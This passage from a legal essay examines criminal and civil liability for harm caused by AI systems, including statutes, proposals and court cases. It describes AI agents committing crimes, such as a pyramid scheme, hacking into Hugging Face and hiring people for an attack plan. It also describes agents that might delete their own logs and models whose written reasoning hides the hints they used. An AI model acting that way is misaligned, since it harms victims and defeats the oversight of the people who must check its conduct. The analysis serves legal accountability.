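*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) is about AI agents that hire people. Platforms such as RentAHuman already let an agent pay someone to run an errand. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme using hired workers who may each know only their own part.

Krook considers five scenarios, each involving a user, an agent, a developer and a hired worker. Of the twenty outcomes, he finds the party clearly liable in one and not liable in nine. This overstates the gap in liability, because five of those nine concern the agent itself, and he does not want to prosecute agents.

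He would impose strict liability on users and hired workers for risks that are common knowledge, and punish users who knowingly bypass a model's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability for systemic harm, by analogy with chemical manufacturers whose products poison a river. They would also be liable as a group. A court could find a company reckless without finding that any individual was, based on its systems, for example if it had a poor safety culture and no proper testing. This develops the Australian idea of corporate culture. But it may stretch the word "reckless" too far, because a company that never considered a danger is careless rather than reckless.

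Krook models his rule for users on Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for the harm it does. That is a civil statute, so it offers little support for criminal convictions. The rule is also less strict than its name implies, since Krook concedes that his test would probably involve foreseeability in practice. If users are liable only for dangers that everyone knows about, most of those convicted will have been negligent, and a user whose agent does something unheard of will not be convicted.

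The online essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes a simpler rule, under which anyone who deploys a model would be liable for what it does as if they had done it themselves. Where an offence requires intent, the court would ask whether the AI had it. OpenAI would therefore be guilty of hacking Hugging Face if its agents intended to get in, whatever its staff intended. The rule resembles Diamantis's plan to treat an AI as an employee, but it would also apply to an individual who runs a downloaded model at home.

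### Florida's proposal and the GUARD Act

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants criminal penalties for companies whose AI products participate in crimes, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). He said that "a chatbot cannot be charged" but the corporation that designed and trained it can. His proposal of 8 September covers any company that owns, controls or distributes such a product, including one with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. Courts could order fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring, and could suspend the company's activity in the state.

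Uthmeier's office did not publish a full bill or specify what a company would have to know or intend, so it is impossible to tell whether he is proposing strict liability or a broader version of aiding a crime. The word "distributes" could cover an app store that knows nothing about how a chatbot works. *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that lawmakers will not consider any legislation before March 2027 unless someone calls a special session.

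The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), S. 3062, is a more precise text. Josh Hawley introduced it in October 2025 with senators from both parties. Most of the bill is about checking users' ages and keeping children away from AI companions, but it would also create two new crimes. The Judiciary Committee sent an amended version to the full Senate on 11 May 2026. There was no sign of a floor vote by early December, so the bill will probably lapse when this Congress ends in January.

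The committee narrowed the crimes but raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per offence. The original version covered anyone who designed, developed or made available a chatbot, if they knew or recklessly disregarded that it posed a risk of drawing minors into sexual conduct, or that it encouraged suicide or imminent violence by anyone. The amended version covers only those who make a chatbot available to the public. They must know or recklessly disregard that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or supplies them with sexually explicit material, or that it solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit suicide, self-harm or violence. Phoenix Ikner was 20 at the time of the Florida shooting, so the amended crime would not cover his conversations.

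Because the bill requires the prosecution to prove what the provider knew or disregarded, it does not create a true failure-to-prevent offence, although it punishes much the same lack of care. The prosecution does not have to prove that a child was hurt or that the chatbot intended anything.

| Design | Who could be guilty | What the prosecution must prove | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 199 | A large organisation | A person associated with it committed fraud, intending to benefit it or its client | Reasonable procedures, which the organisation must prove |
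| Slabe | A company that developed and deployed the system | The system caused serious harm | Reasonable precautions, which the company must prove |
| Krook's rule for users | Users and hired workers | A crime resulted from a commonly known risk | Probably that the risk was not common knowledge |
| No-fault essay | Anyone who deploys the system | The system did what would be a crime for a person | None based on care |
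| Florida | Companies that own, control or distribute the system | The system participated in a crime; any further requirement is unknown | Unknown |
| GUARD Act, as amended | Anyone who makes the chatbot available to the public | The chatbot does one of the listed things to minors, and the provider knew or recklessly disregarded this | None needed, since the prosecution must prove fault |

### Punishment without fault

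One reader of the no-fault essay objected that if a dog bites someone, its owner should pay the medical bills, but it would be "frankly deranged" to treat the owner as having bitten the victim. The essayist replied that an AI is more like an employee than a dog, and that companies would mostly face fines. Another reader answered that if a single employee had hacked Hugging Face, prosecutors would be very unlikely to charge OpenAI and would charge the employee instead.

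Fines also do not solve the problem for individuals, who can go to prison. The author would treat them more leniently, but readers pointed out that anyone sensible would form a company to run the model. Krook's rule could be even harsher on hired workers. In another of his scenarios, an agent planning a terrorist attack pays one person to buy a backpack and another to find a sports stadium. Neither person has done anything that ought to be criminal, even if everybody knows that some agents break the law.

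Slabe rejects strict liability for serious crimes because convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation that a conviction expresses. He would keep it for regulatory duties, such as reporting an incident by a deadline. That seems the right line to draw, because a conviction for hacking or homicide reflects far more on a person's character than a $250 fine over a dirty warehouse. The name of Slabe's offence is also fairer, because it describes the company's wrong as failing to prevent an intrusion rather than carrying it out.

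His defence does not remove the objection completely. A company might have taken every sensible precaution and still be unable to prove it.

### Who has to prove the precautions

Slabe describes his offence as negligence with the burden of persuasion reversed. If jurors think it exactly as likely as not that a company's precautions were reasonable, they must acquit it of ordinary criminal negligence but convict it under Slabe's rule.

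The main argument for reversing the burden of proof is that the company has the evidence. It knows which tests it ran, who saw the results and why it released the model, while a prosecutor may have difficulty obtaining the documents. A similar rule has applied to British employers for decades. If accused of breaching their general safety duties to workers, they must prove that they did everything reasonably practicable. The English Court of Appeal held in 2002 that this was compatible with the presumption of innocence. The US Supreme Court has also let legislatures make defendants prove some defences, provided the prosecution proves every element of the crime.

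A legislature that found this too harsh could follow Park and require the company to produce evidence of its precautions, which the prosecution would then have to prove inadequate beyond reasonable doubt. The company would still disclose most of the relevant documents. The AI Agent Accountability Act seems more cautious than either model, since it makes the lack of reasonable precautions part of the offence. The GUARD Act leaves the whole burden with the prosecution, and Florida has not said where it would place the burden.

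Under the no-fault rule, this dispute would not arise, because precautions would be irrelevant to guilt. Trials would be simpler, but careful defendants could not use their precautions as a defence, which is the argument they would most want to make.

### Careful companies and useful systems

A company that is punished only for carelessness can avoid punishment by being careful. A strictly liable company will sometimes be punished however careful it is, so it may also do less of the activity. Slabe argues that discouraging some transport of nuclear waste does society little harm, but that the beneficial uses of AI are not so limited. The essay answers that companies should be able to invest in safeguards until their fines are far lower than their profits. This may be true of OpenAI or Google, but it is less likely to be true of a hospital or a small firm that runs a free model.

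Florida's proposal could deter more than either, because a court might suspend a service used by millions of people over one user's crime. If the final bill allowed it, the court could limit the disruption by suspending only the feature that caused the harm.

A reader of the essay warned that fault-based rules also create a bad incentive, because companies may test less if prosecutors can use the results against them, as with the minibus engineer's report. Strict liability removes this problem because ignorance is no defence. Slabe's reversed burden of proof partly solves it, since a company that has not tested its system will struggle to prove that its precautions were reasonable, but a company might still choose tests that it expects its system to pass.

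### Safeguards on paper

Another risk is that a "reasonable procedures" defence will protect companies that write safety rules but seldom enforce them. In a trial under Slabe's offence, Uber's lawyers could have told the jury about the company's cabin cameras and its ban on phones, even though managers seldom watched the recordings. The no-fault essay makes this its main argument for strict liability, under which companies get no credit for "bureaucratic processes that render them blameless".

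A company's procedures must have been reasonable, not merely have existed. The Home Office's official guide to section 199, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, is only advisory, so following it does not guarantee an acquittal. It recommends that companies assess their risks, check the people they deal with, train staff and monitor whether the measures work. An AI developer's equivalent of monitoring would be to try to escape from its own test environment before running a model in it.

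A jury applied such a test in 2018, when it convicted Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment company with about 30 employees, of failing to prevent bribery. The jury rejected Skansen's argument that such a small business did not need elaborate controls. The judge imposed no punishment because the company was dormant and had no assets.

### How often prosecutors win

Skansen is one of only a handful of companies known to have been convicted of failing to prevent bribery since that offence took effect in July 2011. Most of the others pleaded guilty, including the oil services company Petrofac in 2021 and the commodity trader Glencore's British arm in 2022. When the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which handles the largest cases, charged United Insurance Brokers in June 2025, none of its own charges under the bribery offence had gone before a jury, according to Mondaq's *SFO update* (2025). Prosecutors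 brought their first charge under the tax evasion offences only in 2025, eight years after Parliament created them.

Warlow and Clegg's *The failure to prevent fraud offence* reports that section 199 had produced no charges or confirmed investigations six months after it took effect. They were not surprised, because the offence covers only conduct after that date and corporate investigations are slow. Clifford Chance's *SFO taking a forceful but flexible approach to enforcement* (2026) reports that the SFO was actively looking for a first case. In August 2026, the firm's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) still described the numbers of new corporate investigations and completed cases as relatively low.

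The number of convictions understates the effect of these offences because large companies often settle. In 2020 Airbus agreed to pay €991 million in Britain over five counts of failing to prevent bribery, more than 4,000 times its later fine for the deaths on flight 447. But other companies learn little from a settlement about which procedures a jury would accept, and settling avoids the public trial of safeguards that Slabe hopes for.

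Slabe expects few convictions and says his aim is to change how the industry behaves. Britain's few convictions could reflect such a change, since companies have spent heavily on compliance, but they could equally reflect prosecutors finding these cases too slow and expensive to bring.

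## Product liability and other civil claims

A failure-to-prevent offence still needs a prosecutor who is willing to bring a charge. An injured person can sue without one. The most useful claim is often product liability, the civil liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by a defective product, because it usually does not depend on what anyone knew or intended. (Managers who leave a dangerous product on sale can also face prosecution, as in the leather-spray case.)

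### What a claimant must prove

The claimant has to prove that the defendant supplied a product, that it was defective, that the claimant suffered a kind of damage the law covers, and that the defect caused the damage.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether software is a product, because the older rules were written for physical goods. If a court treats a program as a service, the claimant normally has to prove negligence instead.

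American courts recognise three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a cracked brake disc. Defects of this kind seldom matter for software, since every copy is the same. A design defect affects every copy. The third kind is the maker's failure to warn of a danger.

Courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger. If Uber had sold its test car to the public, a claimant could have pointed to Volvo's emergency braking as the alternative, since it was already in the car and Uber had switched it off.

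Both tests are hard to apply to a system that learns. Ordinary users may have no settled idea of how safe a new kind of machine should be. A self-driving car might crash less often than people do but still make mistakes that no sober person would make, and it is unclear whether such a car meets its users' expectations of safety. The risk-utility test is difficult because a claimant cannot point to a faulty line in a neural network. But a claimant can criticise the developers' decisions, such as which data they used for training and the conditions in which they allowed the system to operate. The munition in the minibus case, for example, would have been safer if its developers had prevented it from launching at dusk.

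A claimant who alleges a failure to warn must show that the maker knew or should have known of the risk, and that a proper warning would have prevented the harm. A manual that restricted the munition to daylight might have saved the passengers, but only if someone with the power to stop the launch had read and followed it.

Under traditional product liability law, courts also judge a product by its condition when it left the maker. If a system learns dangerous behavior six months after it is sold, the maker can argue that it was safe on the day of sale. The claimant's best response is that the system was already defective because it could learn such behavior. European law now largely accepts this argument.

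### The EU's new directive

The European Parliament and Council's 2024 *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985. It treats software as a product, whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a product it sells is responsible for defects in the software.

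Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable" for the resulting harm. Andreas Matthias had argued that it would be unjust to blame manufacturers for what they could not predict. Most of his objection does not apply to the directive, which requires manufacturers to pay compensation whether or not they were at fault.

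The manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. The ability to send out updates is enough to establish control. If continued learning substantially changes a product, it counts as newly supplied, and the ten-year period for bringing claims starts again.

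The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but in several situations the court must apply a presumption in the claimant's favour. The defendant may try to disprove any of the presumptions in the table.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant did not disclose relevant evidence when it had to | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
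| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

If a home-care robot drops a woman while lifting her out of bed, she first has to present enough evidence to make her claim against the maker plausible. The court can then order the maker to disclose its test results in a form she can understand, while protecting trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective.

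If the maker complies, her expert may still be unable to find the fault among millions of numerical weights. She can then argue that proof is excessively difficult, without having to explain which features of the AI make it so. She only has to show that a defect is likely, perhaps because other robots began dropping people after the same update. The maker would then have to rebut the presumption or prove a defence.

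The most important defence for AI developers concerns undiscoverable defects. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under its control. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. The defence seems to conflict with the preamble's remark about unexpected behaviour, and courts will have to decide how far it protects makers of learning systems. On a sensible reading, a maker who knew that its robot sometimes dropped people could not use the defence, even if nobody could have predicted when. Countries may also remove the defence for particular kinds of product, if they can justify this in the public interest.

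The directive covers only certain kinds of damage: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to most private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses a customer's money. Only individuals can claim for their own damage, so if OpenAI's agents had broken into a European company, that company would have needed another legal basis for its claim.

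The manufacturer owes the victim the full amount even if another person shares the blame, unless that person is the victim or someone for whom the victim is responsible. If several companies are liable, each can owe the full amount, and no contract with the victim can exclude liability.

The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and countries must change their laws to comply by that date. After Croatia acted in July, the law firm Reed Smith counted Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia as finished, with drafts under way in twelve other countries, including Germany and Italy. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. If a country is late, injured people normally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national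 law consistently with it as far as they can.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In a debate on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. One Green member wanted them to cover testing and development, which would address harm like the attack on Hugging Face. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a centre-right member who had led work on the EU's AI rules thought the AI Act was enough. But the Act is a poor substitute for liability law because it mainly regulates companies and does not give injured people a general right to compensation.

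### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In the United States, judges have had to decide without a statute to guide them whether AI is a product. An important early ruling concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in February 2024 after long conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and the app's maker, Character Technologies.

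In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as a failure to check users' ages, rather than ideas or expressions within it. The judge also declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution.

The EU's directive makes a similar distinction, treating software as a product but not information. This distinction works well for age checks but badly for a chatbot's answers, because what a chatbot says depends on how its developers trained it. A court could classify a harmful reply as either information or a malfunction. Self-driving cars seldom raise this difficulty because complaints about them concern their movements.

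The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. The ruling only allowed the case to continue, so nobody proved that the app was defective or that it caused the boy's death.

### Benavides v. Tesla

One case over Tesla's Autopilot reached a jury verdict. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. Electrek reports that the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

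The claimants argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and had not warned drivers properly. Tesla blamed McGee, who had also been pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the harm at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

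In Florida, a defendant generally pays only its own share of the compensation. Under the EU's directive, if the Tesla was defective, its maker would owe all the compensation for the same crash and could then try to recover part of it from McGee. European courts would probably award much less for the harm, though, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer. On 20 February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed, and two groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages. The Chamber lists the appeal as pending.

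An unusual feature can still be a reasonable alternative design, though the Chamber has a point that courts should not make every carmaker copy the most cautious one. By 2019, General Motors was selling a driver-assistance system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check the driver's eyes. A jury could reasonably find that Tesla might have done the same.

Because the Florida jury divided fault by percentage, it could find the driver mostly responsible and still make the manufacturer pay damages. Kevin Aziz Riad had also relied on Autopilot off the freeway, but the criminal court in California could decide only whether he was guilty.

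### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, want a federal rule for such claims. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), an announcement from Hawley's office, Hawley compares AI with a toy car that breaks and injures a child.

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would let a claimant sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or supplying an unreasonably dangerous defective product. Liability on the last ground would be strict, applying even if the developer had taken "all possible care". Under the bill, a system's design includes the choice of training data, how the developer tested the system, and the system's unexpected skills and behaviours. A court could also infer a defect from the accident itself, without proof of a specific fault, if such accidents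 ordinarily result from defects and nothing else fully explains this one.

A deployer would be liable as a developer if it deliberately misused the system or substantially modified it without the developer's authorisation. It could also have to pay when the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The bill covers financial and reputational injury, which the EU's directive does not. The bill's headings refer to harm to businesses, but its list of who may sue includes only individuals and federal or state attorneys general.

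Several of the bill's tests depend on whether the product was defective "at the time of sale or distribution". OpenAI had not sold or distributed the models that attacked Hugging Face, so it could argue that those tests did not apply. Congress could fix this by extending the tests to cover a developer's own use of a system. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

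### Strict liability for the most powerful models

Even strict product liability requires a defect, and courts may look for one by asking much the same questions as in a negligence case. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability without that requirement for advanced AI, on the ground that developers impose risks on people who never agreed to them. Courts in negligence cases tend to consider whether the developer skipped a particular precaution. They are less well placed to judge whether it should have done far more safety research, or whether it should have released the model at all. A company that has to pay for all the harm has a reason to consider those questions itself.

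Victims can't be fully compensated if the harm is larger than the company could ever pay for. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to a disaster, even if nobody was malicious or reckless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm that nobody could compensate. The expected cost is $100 million. If the same weakness has a 10% chance of first causing a modest accident, punitive damages of $1 billion for that accident would make the developer face the full expected cost before any disaster happens.

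The attack on Hugging Face is close to the kind of case Weil has in mind, because the risk it revealed may matter more than the damage it did. But damages would be hard to set, because nobody has a reliable way to estimate a probability like 1 in 10,000. Two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of a hundred, and the damages would differ by the same factor.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a narrower law. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, would make developers strictly liable only if their model causes at least one of the following, in a single event or over twelve months:

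- more than 100 deaths
- serious injury to more than 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

The bill covers only general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and are powerful enough to cause harm on this scale. It exempts deployers, universities and end users. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model "acted on its own". A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by altered versions.

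The exemptions make the bill easier to defend against the complaint that it would ruin small firms, but the thresholds exclude the Florida State University shooting, the Medicare breach and the minibus strike. The twelve-month rule could matter more than it appears to, because a chatbot used by a billion people might contribute to 100 separate deaths in a year, although lawyers would have to prove causation in each. The institute's outline does not mention compulsory insurance. This is a serious omission, because a developer that has caused a catastrophe may be bankrupt before the first trial.

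Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence instead. A model that can write software, advise patients and run errands produces benefits that its developer cannot charge for. If the developer must pay for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit, it may hold back a model that would do more good than harm. A court applying negligence can consider those benefits when deciding what care was reasonable.

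He would nevertheless change negligence law in two ways. Developers would owe a wider duty to prevent economic and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. And if a model does something close to a crime, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. This would help Hugging Face, and it would give Paul Ohm's comparison between agents and employees an effect in civil law that it lacks in criminal law.

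Ramakrishnan does not think any liability rule is enough by itself. Society depends on developers to discover what their models might do, but the threat of lawsuits discourages them from looking and from publishing what they find. He therefore calls liability after the event "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", and wants the government or neutral experts to check that developers investigate risks before they release models.

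He is right about this. Even under strict liability, a company might avoid finding out whether its model had caused a particular injury. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree less than one might think from their rules, since a regulator could require the tests and a court could still make the developer pay. They mainly disagree about who should bear the cost of an accident that reasonable care would not have prevented.

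### Why weapon makers mostly escape

Because a weapon killed the minibus passengers, their relatives would face further obstacles. The EU's directive has no exception for weapons, so it might apply to a munition first supplied on the European market. However, courts have not yet decided what safety the public may expect from a munition. In the United States, two doctrines protect arms makers.

The contractor defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required one that opened outward. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers it knew about.

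Suppose that the army in the minibus case was American. If the developer had told the army about the 10% error rate and the army had approved the recognition software anyway, the defence would be strong. It would fail if a manager had hidden the error rate to win the contract. The first condition may be harder to meet for software that learns, because an army can specify a maximum error rate without knowing or approving how the software reaches its decisions. The defence generally does not cover stock products, so a company that sells an army the same AI model it sells everyone else may get little protection from it.

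The second doctrine comes from a law that lets people sue the federal government for negligence but excludes claims arising from the military's combatant activities in wartime. The leading case concerned Iran Air flight 655. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which carried the highly automated Aegis air defence system, shot down the airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for a fighter. Relatives sued the government for negligence and the makers of Aegis for defective design.

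In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both claims. It reasoned that in war the military owes no duty of reasonable care to the people it directs force against, even if it has mistaken them for an enemy. It added that letting those people sue the manufacturers would indirectly create such a duty. Under that reasoning, the minibus families would lose against both the army and the developer, regardless of what the engineer reported.

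Other appeals courts extended the exception to contractors who merely provided services in a war zone. The US Supreme Court stopped this on 22 April in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Fluor had employed a Taliban operative at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan through a subcontractor. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him, which let him obtain tools, build a bomb and walk around the base for almost an hour. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who confronted him, survived with permanent brain injuries.

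The court ruled six to three that Hencely's claim could proceed because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of. A contractor is protected if the challenged conduct can fairly count as the military's own decision, but not merely because it took place in wartime.

On that test, launching at dusk was the army's decision but hiding a test report was not, so the ruling gives families a better argument against a developer that misled its customer. It does not expressly overrule Koohi, and a lower court could distinguish Hencely, an American soldier suing over a service contract, from foreign civilians suing over a weapon. Justice Alito, dissenting, warned that contractors would defend themselves by blaming commanders, and juries would have to judge military decisions. That is quite likely here, since the developer's obvious defence is that somebody else chose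 to launch. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that defence contractors would reconsider their risks and prices.

### Making the state pay

If the families cannot sue the developer, the state that used the munition may still owe reparation for what its army did. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak et al., 2026) explains that a state's duty to make reparation does not depend on whether a person or a machine carried out the act.

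The families would still need to show that the state breached an obligation. Bo and colleagues note that it can be difficult to establish whether an unintended harmful incident violates the law of war. An honest and reasonable mistake about a target may not violate it. But the state can be in breach for failing to take feasible precautions, and here it matters less that the knowledge was scattered. If one office in the army knew of the 10% error rate and another ordered the launch, the state would have difficulty claiming that it did not know.

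The larger difficulty is finding someone to bring the claim. Under the usual rules, the families' own government has to bring it and may decline, perhaps because it is an ally of the other state or because its own army fired. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The families usually cannot sue a foreign state in their own country's courts either, because it has immunity. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi crimes sue Germany in Italian courts.

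Iran did take up the case of flight 655. In 1996, almost eight years after the attack, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians who died, about $249,000 for each victim. It did not accept legal liability.

Rebecca Crootof, who opposes convicting commanders for what they could not predict, has proposed a more regular system of "war torts". In a 2016 article she argued that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons. In a 2022 article she went further, arguing that states should pay for civilian harm in armed conflict whether or not the attack was lawful. She intends war torts to supplement war crimes trials, much as civil claims exist alongside criminal law in ordinary life.

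This would help the minibus families, who would have to show only that the munition had killed their relatives, regardless of who had read the engineer's report. A rule covering all weapons also has an advantage over one covering only autonomous weapons, because an army would not save money by switching to a less accurate weapon fired by a human.

The weakness of this scheme is that states would have to agree to it. The governments that use force most often would pay the most, and they can already make voluntary payments without creating a right to them. It is also doubtful how much the payments would change behaviour, because they would come from a treasury and the officers who skipped the tests might never hear about them. A state could reduce that problem by charging the cost to the unit or programme responsible, but the claims process might not identify it.

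### What money cannot do

A real case from Kabul resembles the minibus strike, except that people, rather than an autonomous weapon, chose the target. On 29 August 2021 an American drone crew struck an aid worker's car that the military had mistaken for a car bomb, killing ten civilians, including seven children. The Pentagon offered the relatives payments and disciplined nobody. Relatives who want someone held responsible for the deaths are unlikely to see a larger payment as a substitute.

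Civil awards can be much larger than criminal fines. The punitive damages against Tesla for one death and one injury were hundreds of times the fines against Airbus and Air France for 228 deaths. But companies often settle civil claims without admitting anything, and the public may never learn whether they did wrong. The claimants decide whether to accept a settlement, and a family with hospital bills may have little choice. Prosecutors can also settle, as in the Boeing case, but they are supposed to act for the public.

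Compensation also depends on what the victim lost rather than how badly the defendant behaved. Much of it usually replaces lost earnings, so a careless developer may owe less for killing a poor farmer than for killing a surgeon by the same mistake. Punitive damages respond to the defendant's conduct, but many countries do not allow them. Where they are allowed, the company normally pays them. A criminal court can send a manager to prison, a penalty that insurance cannot cover.

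A civil claim usually requires an injury, but an endangerment charge like the one against Rafaela Vasquez does not. If the munition had misidentified the minibus and missed, the passengers would probably have had no claim for damages. A prosecutor might still have had a case against someone who knew about the errors at dusk and launched anyway.

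## Proving what the system did and what people knew

A prosecutor who charged someone over the minibus strike would have to prove what the munition detected and did, why it targeted the minibus, whose decision allowed this, and what that person knew at the time. A case can fail on any of these points even if the law is clear.

Small doubts also add up. If a jury is 95% sure of each of four independent points, it should be only about 81% sure of all four together. Courts do not do this arithmetic, and the points may not be independent, since one document may prove several of them. But the arithmetic helps explain how a case can have strong evidence on every point and still leave a reasonable doubt.

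### What the system recorded

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which typically saves the speed, braking and accelerator position for the last five seconds before a crash. This data can show that a driver did nothing, but it reveals little about what the software detected. For many self-driving cars, UN rules also require a record of when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre. Those times may establish who was responsible for the driving, but not why the car failed to stop, because the required record leaves out camera images and the software's classification of objects. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash in detail because Uber's test car logged far more than the rules require.

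AI agents can leave fuller records. A transcript may contain the agent's instructions, its written reasoning, every command it sent to another program and every reply. METR's account of the attack on Hugging Face, which involved tens of thousands of messages between agents, illustrates how much can survive. But the developer decides what to log and how long to keep it, and an agent with enough access might delete or alter its own records. The victim's server logs are a valuable check because the developer does not control them.

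When a munition explodes, it destroys any data it has not already transmitted. The army may still have orders, target files, video and damage assessments. Bo and colleagues suggest that digital logs could help investigators trace an attack to particular people. They add that opaque software makes incidents harder to assess, and that the overall effect on investigations is not well understood.

### Why the system did it

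The prosecution does not always need to explain fully how the harm came about. In the leather-spray case, ruling out other causes was enough. Still, the reason for a system's action often matters, because it affects whether a better design would have prevented the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it.

The easiest method is to read the reasoning that a language model writes before it acts, but that reasoning can be misleading. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave models hints about the answers to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A court that treated such reasoning as a reliable account of why the system acted could convict the wrong person or miss the real cause.

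Researchers can also identify patterns in a neural network's internal activity that correspond to particular concepts, and can sometimes change the model's behaviour by altering those patterns. They cannot yet fully explain why a large model took a particular action, so an expert who claimed to have found the sole reason would be overstating the science.

Running the system again is more promising. Experts could feed the munition's last image into the same version of its software, then brighten the image and see whether the software still classified the minibus as a military vehicle. They could also run an agent with and without a suspect instruction, as experts might do in the Alien Chat appeal. If, hypothetically, the agent broke into another computer in 40 of 100 runs with the instruction and 2 of 100 without it, the instruction probably made break-ins more likely. But the experts would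 need the exact software, settings and inputs, and an agent's online environment is hard to recreate once websites have changed. Even a good experiment shows only what the system tends to do and can't prove what caused it to act on one occasion.

American federal judges already require expert testimony to rest on sufficient data and reliable methods. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces the text of a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same test when a party offers a machine's output without an expert, but would exempt simple scientific instruments. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the supervising committee sent the proposal back for further study in June 2026. Critics had complained that it might cover routine evidence such as location data, or force poorer parties to hire expensive experts.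 Utah's own rule on machine-generated evidence took effect in March, according to the Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026).

*Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) also objects that a lawyer cannot discredit "a system you know nothing about" as they would a human expert. Defendants in American criminal trials also have a constitutional right to confront prosecution witnesses. Repeatable experiments largely meet this concern, as long as the expert who ran them testifies and the defence can run its own.

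### Horizon and the computer presumption

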